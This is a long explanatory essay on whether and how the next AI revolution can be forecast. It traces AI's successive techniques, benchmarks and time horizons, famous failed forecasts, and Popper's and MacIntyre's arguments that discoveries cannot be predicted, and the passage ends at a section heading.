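# Predicting the Next AI Revolution: What Forecasts Can and Cannot Say When Techniques Change

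## AI's successive waves and the terms used to describe them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things for which people use their intelligence, such as proving a theorem, recognising a face or translating a letter. The field has had that name since the mid-1950s, but the way it builds systems has changed several times. A technique is a general way of building AI systems, such as writing rules by hand or training a neural network on a large body of text. A wave is a period in which one technique draws most of the research, money and attention in AI. The dates given for waves mostly mark when the money and attention moved. The ideas behind a technique are often decades older than its wave, and engineers keep using the technique long after the wave has passed.

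### Hand-written rules

In the first wave, from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, a programmer described a problem in symbols and wrote rules for turning one arrangement of symbols into another. The computer then searched for a sequence of steps from the starting point to the goal. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica* this way. The number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. If ten moves are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Symbolic programs therefore needed rules of thumb for discarding unpromising sequences, and they did best on small, well-defined problems such as solving logic puzzles and moving toy blocks on a simulated table.

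Expert systems, which reached their commercial peak in the 1980s, relied on knowledge collected from specialists. Engineers interviewed the specialists and wrote down what they knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, matched the rules to the facts of a case and chained the conclusions together. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, used around 600 rules about bacterial infections to recommend antibiotics. XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, checked and completed customers' orders. But people had to write and update every rule, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for them declined at the end of the 1980s.

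### Learning from examples

Statistical learning, the main approach of the 1990s and 2000s, drops most of the hand-written rules. The programmer supplies examples with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts numbers inside the program, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. A spam filter, for instance, uses thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam to calculate how much weight to give each word. People still had to choose which features of the data the program would use, which was fairly easy for words but very hard for photographs. Older techniques also remained in use. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on fast search and a scoring function that engineers and chess players had developed together.

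A neural network is a statistical learner whose parameters are arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f* to the next layer: output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights and *b* the constant, which training also adjusts. Training starts with random weights. The network produces an output, a procedure called backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After millions of repetitions, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures and the later ones to whole objects, though no one programmed them to.

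The "deep" in deep learning means only that the network has many layers. People usually date the deep learning wave from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All five of their network's guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers had known about backpropagation since the 1980s, but by 2012 they had more labelled pictures and more graphics chips that could do the arithmetic.

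Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions instead of showing it the right answers. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined reinforcement learning with deep networks and search in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Reinforcement learning appears twice more below, applied to language models.

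### From language models to agents

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design for processing sequences such as sentences. Earlier designs processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes the whole passage at once. For each word, it computes how much weight to give every other word in working out that word's meaning, an operation called attention. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention lets the network connect "it" with "trophy". Because graphics chips can run the computations for all the words in parallel, developers could train much larger networks on much more text.

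A large language model (LLM) is such a network. Developers split an enormous amount of text into short pieces, called tokens, and train the network to predict each token from those before it. To write, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could often carry out a task when the prompt included two or three examples of it.

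An LLM that has had only this training continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. A second stage of training turns it into a chat model. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and others rank answers the model has produced. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM towards answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model of this kind with a simple chat page, on 30 November 2022. Specialists already knew most of what went into it, but it brought LLMs to the general public within weeks.

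Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. These are LLMs that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before they answer. During training, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable solutions, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In use, the model writes out long working before its reply, and more computation at this stage often produces a better answer. Marking by program is easy in mathematics and coding but hard where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this difference with the uneven progress of recent models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) places reasoning models at the core of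 the last two years' improvements. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such models, but its usage figures are consistent with it. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to its most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold.

Agents, the wave of 2025 and 2026, are LLMs that work in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, and the model writes a command, such as one to search the web, edit a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the job is done or the budget runs out. In autoresearch, a small example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a model, runs five-minute experiments overnight on a single graphics chip, and keeps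 the changes that help.

An AI agent's performance depends a good deal on the software around its model. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the technology investor Nathan Benaich (2026) describes a controlled study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese LLM, on 100 repair jobs from open-source software. Better tools, context and feedback raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to the model's weights. An agent may therefore fail because of its model or the software around it, and testing the two together is not enough to identify the cause.

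The number of waves depends on how they are defined. Everything since 2012 is built on deep neural networks, and chat models, reasoning models and agents are all LLMs with additional training or software. Counting by underlying mechanism could therefore give one wave since 2012, while counting by product gives five. The count matters to a forecaster because another change soon looks likely if there have been five in fourteen years, but not if there has been only one.

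### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof in November 2026. Yet Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own everyday work, none met its standard for an employee. How far AI now speeds up its own development is in dispute. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic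 was very roughly twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. The same article reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and S-curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the source of the repair jobs in the GLM-5.1 study, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a system's score is the percentage for which it writes a fix that passes the tests. Fixed tasks make scores comparable from year to year, but no score can exceed 100%. Benaich observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years. Scores then stop rising even if the systems keep improving.

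The time horizon is an attempt at a measure without such a ceiling. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-workers at METR introduced it as the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes: it succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people 50 minutes. The researchers time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

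*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* the 50% time horizon and β a number for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 50-minute horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person twelve and a half minutes and on 20% of those that take 200 minutes.

The figure does not measure how long the model runs, and a model may finish a 50-minute task in two minutes. It also depends on which tasks are in the set. Most are in software. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a long one, which is to speed up a program for trade executions with custom code for graphics chips and takes human programmers about eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, argues that the horizons are far shorter on real work inside AI companies, where tasks are messier. The measure also has a practical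 ceiling, because someone has to find longer tasks and establish how long people take to do them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, as the share of households with a telephone did. The standard formula is *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), in which *L* is the ceiling, *k* the rate of growth and *m* the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*k* leaves this early part practically unchanged. A forecaster who has only early data can therefore estimate the growth rate quite well and still have almost no idea where growth will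 stop. When growth does flatten, the cause may be a limit of the technique, of its funding or merely of the benchmark.

### Three questions and four views

A revolution is a development that people later judge to have changed what AI can do, how engineers build it, or how it affects society. People discussing the next revolution tend to conflate three questions: whether one will come, which development it will be, and when it will happen.

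A forecast can be right that a new era of AI is coming but wrong about which technique will produce it or when. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme that began in 1982, expected a new era and chose logic programming, a descendant of the symbolic approach, as its basis. The new era came some thirty years later, from neural networks. The researchers who championed neural networks in the 1980s had backed the right technique, but any of them who expected it to take over within a few years were wrong by a quarter of a century. The transformer was published in 2017, but a reader that year had no obvious way to tell that the public would take notice in late 2022.

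The questions also call for different evidence. The number of past waves bears on whether another will come, but not on which development it will be. To predict the development, a forecaster needs some understanding of what researchers are trying and why it might work. A measured trend may help predict the date, provided it tracks the thing in question, but it can give a year in which systems should reach some level of performance without showing what kind of system will reach it.

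Two more terms help describe where people disagree. A limitation is something current AI systems fail to do, whatever the reason. Extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a present state or a past rate of change will continue.

There are four competing views on predicting the next AI revolution. The first is that nobody can predict a genuinely new discovery, so nobody can say in advance what the next revolution will consist of. The second is that a proper understanding of current systems' limitations shows how far their technique can go. The third is that trends in AI outlast the techniques behind them, so a forecaster can extrapolate without knowing what comes next. The fourth is that a forecast should start from how difficult the tasks themselves are, regardless of the current technique.

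## How a development comes to count as a revolution

A development in AI may count as a revolution for the novelty of its technique, for what it enables systems to do, or for its effect on the economy and on how people live. It can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 brought a large jump in capability, but its technique dated from the 1980s. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol years before most Go players thought a program could, but it had little effect on the economy outside research. A forecast of "an AI revolution by 2030" is very hard to prove wrong unless it specifies a criterion.

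### Technique, capability and effect

The idea that research moves by revolutions owes most to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists in normal periods work within a paradigm, which supplies puzzles and the tools for solving them. Especially worrying puzzles that resist solution are called anomalies. When scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can solve them, the field enters a crisis, and a revolution occurs if a rival paradigm replaces the old one.

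Kuhn was writing about how researchers work, so his account applies mainly to technique. It fits the end of expert systems fairly well, because engineers kept finding that they needed more rules than anyone could write. It fits 2012 less well, because vision researchers had little sense of crisis. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to about 26% in 2011, which was slow but ordinary progress. A forecaster who waits for a crisis may therefore miss the change. Kuhn also observed that a new paradigm starts with a few solved problems and a promise of more, so its first converts act partly on faith. A prediction would be most useful at this early stage, when good evidence for the paradigm is scarce.

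Economists have a stricter idea of what makes an effect large. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, seem to drive whole eras of growth. A technology is general-purpose if many industries use it, it has a lot of room to improve, and improving it makes research in those industries more productive. The electric motor, for example, made it worthwhile to redesign factories, which no longer had to arrange their machines around a central steam engine.

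Such effects can take decades to appear in national statistics. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, dated America's electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and its information technology era from 1971, and found that productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than at other times. An economist relying on productivity figures in 1905 could therefore have concluded that electricity mattered little.

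"Large" changes can also differ greatly in size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three levels, all involving change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human welfare, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The levels need not arrive in order. Nuclear weapons never led directly to broader change, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that a sudden advance could have radical effects without any smaller ones first as a warning.

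Capability is easier to measure than economic effect because researchers can run two systems on the same tasks. But those tasks may not measure what makes people want to use one of the systems, which is roughly what happened with ChatGPT.

### The transformer and ChatGPT

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer mainly as an advance in machine translation. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a program's translation matches human ones, the model scored 28.4 from English to German, over two points better than the previous best. It scored 41.8 from English to French after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. The model could also analyse the grammar of English sentences, and the paper ended with a plan to try images, audio and video. The technique was plainly new, but the gain in capability was solid rather than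 broad, and it had no economic effect that year.

One colleague at Google doubted that the transformer would work, and the conference's three reviewers ranged from lukewarm to extremely positive. Yet the poster session in December 2017 drew a crowd that stayed until closing time. Shazeer proposed that Google drop its search index and train a huge transformer instead, which one of his co-authors considered ridiculous. Several of the inventors have since said that they knew they had something big. But they said so about seven years later, knowing how things had turned out, so their recollections are weaker evidence than the paper itself, which made modest claims about translation. By 2024, according to NVIDIA, other researchers had cited the paper more than 100,000 times.

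The public noticed ChatGPT first, and its popularity puzzled specialists. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a research preview, trained with the same methods as its earlier model InstructGPT except for slight differences in data collection. The underlying language model had finished training early that year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told him that ChatGPT and its predecessors did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year, and that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

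OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that the company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised products and changed its mind only in November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the magazine, "None of us were that enamored by it." Willison (2023) quotes an employee's account of a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. The bets were casual, but the people making them knew the system better than almost anyone, and they were wrong by a factor of at least ten. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports estimates that it had 100 million users by January.

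Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did better, writing on the day ChatGPT launched that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal, i think". But he gave no number or date, and he called ChatGPT an early demo.

The best-known verdict on ChatGPT from outside the company came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* reports his reasoning that the underlying techniques were not new and that many laboratories had made similar tools. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, reports that AI researchers generally agreed, and that LeCun forecast OpenAI would soon face competitors with much the same technology, which proved correct within months. LeCun was talking about technique and was right about it, although people now sometimes quote his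 remark as a blunder.

Meta's experience shows that technique had little to do with which system counted as a revolution. In the summer of 2022 the company released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that was sometimes incoherent or offensive. That autumn it released Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew the public demo after three days because of the model's errors and bias. Carpenter thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was reliable enough and pleasant to use. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after ChatGPT had succeeded, and OpenAI's staff had used the product for months without foreseeing its success.

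### Revolutions announced in advance

Other revolutions were announced well in advance and then failed or came late. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which relied on logic programming, spent roughly $400 million over ten years. Its leaders hoped for computers that could converse, translate and reason over large stores of knowledge. Its engineers developed much of the planned technique, including parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly. But by 1992 the project had delivered little of the hoped-for capability, and no machine that could converse. It also had little economic effect, because ordinary workstations had become so fast that hardly anyone wanted special hardware.

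In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM announced that the system would move into medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business. A quiz clue has one right answer, which usually appears in some text, whereas a patient's record is full of gaps and abbreviations, and specialists may disagree about the treatment. LeCun brought up Watson when he spoke about ChatGPT in January 2023. The comparison was fair at the time, because both systems had impressed the public in a setting where mistakes did little harm.

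Forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong mainly about the date. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Someone scoring the forecasts in 2021 would have judged them wrong, but might now judge them right about the development and several years early.

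Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hundreds of AI products for reading scans have reached the market, so part of the capability he predicted has arrived. But a radiologist also decides which scans a patient needs, discusses the results with other doctors and takes legal responsibility for them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only reading images.

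These are four famous disappointments, so they cannot show how often announced revolutions fail. The Watson and radiologist cases do illustrate one mistake, which is to assume that a capability shown in a contest or on a benchmark will affect a profession within a few years.

### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general theory around the gap between capability and effect. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they put AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

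A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages with an example from law. Developing a better LLM is invention, turning it into a good tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt it is diffusion. In their view, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, a few are innovations, and diffusion is still a long way off. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which people change how they work to suit the technology. He also warns that testing a model does not show whether a product that uses it is useful.

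This accounts well for Watson and for Hinton's radiologists. ChatGPT is harder to place. It gained a hundred million users in two months, which is very fast for any product, but a person can sign up in a minute. A law firm that reorganises itself around a tool has to change its training, its fees and its rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the sign-ups early adoption and say that the larger economic effects depend on changes like the law firm's.

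Narayanan and Kapoor have also warned against judging the theory by the latest product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) describes a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that August. They found this strange, arguing that if one update to one product can change someone's view of where AI is going, that person probably had little evidence for it to begin with. The advice is sound, but it applies to impressive releases as well as poor ones, which makes the theory difficult to test over a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor admit something close to this when they say that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

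The theory's weakest assumption, as a guide to the future, is probably that people will do the adapting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes the passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. An AI agent that can rewrite a company's software may be able to do part of the adapting, which an electric motor could not. In that case, the decades that electricity took would be a poor guide to AI. Such an agent would still not remove delays that come from law, liability or trust.

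### The study of 16,625 papers

In January 2019 *MIT Technology Review* tried to find the next change of technique in the research literature. For *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), the magazine downloaded the abstract of every paper added up to 18 November 2018 to the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work. It then counted how often particular words appeared each year.

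The counts showed three shifts. Around the turn of the century, words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" declined while "data", "network" and "performance" rose, as researchers moved from hand-written knowledge to machine learning. From the early 2010s, mentions of neural networks overtook those of other learning methods. In the last few years before the study, mentions of reinforcement learning grew quickly. Hao noted that the section went back only to 1993 and held a fraction of each year's research.

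None of the three shifts was a move away from deep learning. Neural networks were still gaining ground, and the reinforcement learning that had excited researchers since AlphaGo also used deep networks. Hao based the suggestion that the era might be ending on a separate argument from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. He argued that a different technique had dominated almost every decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks (which reason with probabilities) in the 1990s, support vector machines (another statistical method) in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos said the 2020s should follow the same pattern.

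That is an extrapolation from six cases, which depend on how each decade is labeled. Many historians would label the 1960s as a decade of symbolic programs, and knowledge-based systems are themselves a symbolic approach. Relabeling the decades accordingly leaves one technique dominant for about thirty years, and the pattern of one per decade disappears.

The claim also varied in strength depending on who repeated it. According to the subheading in a blog's copy of *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* from the day of publication, the study suggests that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". In a 2022 copy of the magazine's own page, the wording is "may come to an end". Robitzki, a reporter at the website Futurism, wrote that researchers' attention was already shifting away from deep learning, which the word counts did not show.

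Three weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer whose fluent text surprised many researchers. GPT-3 and ChatGPT followed, and every leading AI system of the 2020s so far has been a deep neural network. TechTarget reports that the same magazine's 2026 list of what matters in AI included "LLMs+", on the reasoning that what comes after LLMs might be more LLMs. Domingos can claim partial credit, because transformers displaced the network designs popular in 2018, but he and Hao were discussing the end of deep learning, which has not happened.

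The word counts were unlikely to reveal the importance of the transformer. It was seventeen months old when the data ended, too recent to show up in a study of long trends. Vaswani and colleagues had also filed their paper under language and machine learning instead of artificial intelligence, so it was probably not among the 16,625 papers studied.

### Hindsight selection

The transformer was simple, set records, and trained quickly on the chips that companies were already buying. It seems easy to spot in hindsight partly for those reasons, and partly because people remember the candidates that won and forget others that looked just as good. At the December 2017 conference where Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer, Hinton and two co-authors presented capsule networks, a new design for recognising objects from different angles. Hinton was one of the field's most famous researchers,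 and capsule networks attracted far more press coverage than most technical papers. A well-read observer at the time could reasonably have picked them as the next revolution, but few people outside the field remember them now.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that researchers publish 1,000 new designs in a year, that 50 of them set a record on some task, and that two of those 50 go on to change the field. A historian who studies the two winners finds that both set records, so the sign was present 100% of the time. A forecaster standing in that year needs the reverse figure, the chance that a record-setting design will turn out to be important. By Bayes' rule,

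*P*(important | record) = *P*(record | important) × *P*(important) / *P*(record) = 1 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04.

The sign that looked infallible to the historian is wrong 96% of the time as a prediction. It is still useful because it raises the chance that a development will become a revolution from 0.2% to 4%, but that is far too low to identify which one will.

Kuhn described a related process in science. After a revolution, the winners rewrite the textbooks, and students learn the history of the field as steady progress towards the current paradigm. The new textbooks leave out the abandoned alternatives, and with them most of the evidence of how uncertain the choice once was.

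The remedy is to find lists that people wrote before the outcome. In a version of their paper that cites work up to 2021, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named two technologies that might plausibly transform society, large transformer language models and offline reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions from records of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment data, without trying things out for itself. They called the two technologies examples, not predictions, and added that AI researchers would probably find language models the more plausible. Language models came into wide use the following year, while offline reinforcement learning has had no comparable effect. Reinforcement learning did become central to reasoning models, but those models learn from their own new attempts rather than from old records. One success out of two is a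 good result, but two examples are far too few to show skill.

Forecasting tournaments collect such guesses on a larger scale and score them later. But even a complete list could contain only candidates that somebody had already thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a discovery.

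## The view that new discoveries cannot be predicted

Popper (1902–1994) argued against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws or patterns and that social science should use them to predict the future. He mainly had Marxism in mind, but his argument applies to any forecast that depends on what people will discover, as forecasts about AI usually do.

### Popper's argument

*The Poverty of Historicism* came out as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. Popper summed up his case in the book's preface, which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. In shortened form, the argument runs:

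1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that predicts events as physics does.
5. So the main aim of historicism is a mistake.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and mass starvation would follow. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

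Popper considered step 2 decisive. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that a new theory has to go beyond existing knowledge and so requires a leap of the imagination. He admitted that this did not prove step 2, but said he had a proof elsewhere. It appeared in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, where he credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says the proof establishes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods.

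Suppose that at nine o'clock someone asks a computer to predict the result of a calculation it will finish at noon. If the only way to get the result is to do the calculation, the computer can't answer until noon, which is too late for a prediction. If it finds a shortcut and gets the result by ten, the result is no longer in the future. Popper extended this reasoning to whole societies of predictors. On his view, AI researchers cannot work out in January what they will discover in December, because working it out would mean discovering it in January.

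But Popper's proof only rules out knowing the result itself in advance, not making rough estimates. At nine o'clock the computer may well be able to report that it will finish at about noon, or that the answer will be a number below a thousand. Discoveries are harder to estimate because researchers seldom know how many steps remain.

Step 3 is also stronger than the first two steps justify. A life insurer cannot predict which of its customers will die next year, but it can predict fairly well how many will. Similarly, some features of the future may be predictable even if individual discoveries are not. Popper partly conceded this. He wrote that his argument allowed for predictions that certain developments will happen under certain conditions, as economists try to make, and that it ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge might affect it.

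David Gordon objects in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) that step 2 is true merely by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows them now, but it does not follow that there will be any such knowledge. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but the exam may contain only questions whose answers the students know.

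Popper claimed only that *if* knowledge grows, nobody can have the new knowledge in advance. Because this claim is conditional, step 2 survives Gordon's objection. But the argument as a whole still depends on knowledge continuing to grow in ways that matter, which is itself a forecast based on the past. Eerik Lagerspetz, who reconstructed the argument in *Synthese* in 2004 and defended it against some of its critics, also concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. The objection makes little practical difference for AI, because Gordon himself would bet that things nobody knows today will influence history, and few people who follow AI would disagree.

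### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example from Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. The prediction was therefore impossible to make, because making it required inventing the wheel first.

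The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists the unpredictability of new discoveries as one of four sources of unpredictability in MacIntyre's book. The others are that people cannot predict their own choices before making them, that they try to outguess one another, and that small accidents can have large consequences. These matter for AI too, since OpenAI changed its mind so late about releasing ChatGPT that even someone who knew the technique perfectly could not have predicted from that alone when it would succeed with the public.

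MacIntyre restricted his claim about inventions to *radically* new concepts. He did not count the flying machine, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. This restriction greatly weakens the argument for AI, because most of the field's recent waves combined existing ideas. The 2012 ImageNet winner used a training method from the 1980s, and both reasoning models and agents built on existing LLMs. Even the transformer relied on attention, which translation systems already used, although discarding the rest of the earlier design was a bold step.

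The combinations were still hard to foresee. A field with 500 known ideas has about 125,000 possible pairs and more than 20 million possible sets of three. A forecaster could in principle have described the combination that worked, but would have had little reason to pick it over the others. This difficulty is practical rather than logical, and it can shrink as researchers learn which combinations work.

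MacIntyre also used mathematical logic to argue that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. He imagined a program that predicts which unproved statements, in number theory for example, mathematicians will prove within ten years. He reasoned that the program would have to tell provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can do this for every statement in arithmetic. But MacIntyre had asked the program to identify only some of the statements, and Church's result does not show that this is impossible or that a forecaster cannot do better than chance.

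### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch draws on Popper to distinguish prediction from prophecy. In his view, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. Such a prediction may turn out to be false. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

Knowing what a discovery will be is not enough to predict its effect. Deutsch gave an example in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker. Someone in 1900 predicting future energy production would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. Even if the forecaster had somehow been told about nuclear power, they might have concluded that the world would burn much less fossil fuel from the mid-twentieth century and that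 there would be no global warming. That would also have been wrong, because they would not have known about the later environmental movement against nuclear energy.

The example depends heavily on the year, however. In 1914 H. G. Wells, who had followed the new physics, published a novel in which countries fight with atomic bombs. In 1933, a year after the discovery of the neutron and twelve years before the first bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Some of the necessary discoveries had been made by then, so a well-informed person could predict much more than anyone could in 1900. Similarly, nobody in 2010 could have named the transformer as the basis of the next decade's AI, but from 2017 people could read about it. Forecasters then had to recognise its importance, which is hard for other reasons.

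Walker asked Deutsch about a passage in one of Deutsch's books on achieving immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had ever written that humans would solve a given problem within so many years, that was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way. The defensible claim, he said, is that nothing in current biology suggests that a law of physics limits the human lifespan. A similar claim about AI would be that no known law prevents a machine from doing intellectual work as well as a person. That supports the possibility of such a machine, but it can't be used to predict when one will be built.

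Yet Deutsch also praised a dated forecast, the essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, because it explained why the Soviet system could not last. The dissident Andrei Amalrik, who wrote it, was right that the Soviet Union would collapse and roughly right about when. He was off by seven years if the end came with its dissolution in 1991. But he expected a war with China to cause the collapse, and no such war happened. One case proves little, but it suggests that a dated forecast can be useful even if it gets the mechanism wrong, provided the date comes with a wide margin.

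### Problems that people can state before they solve them

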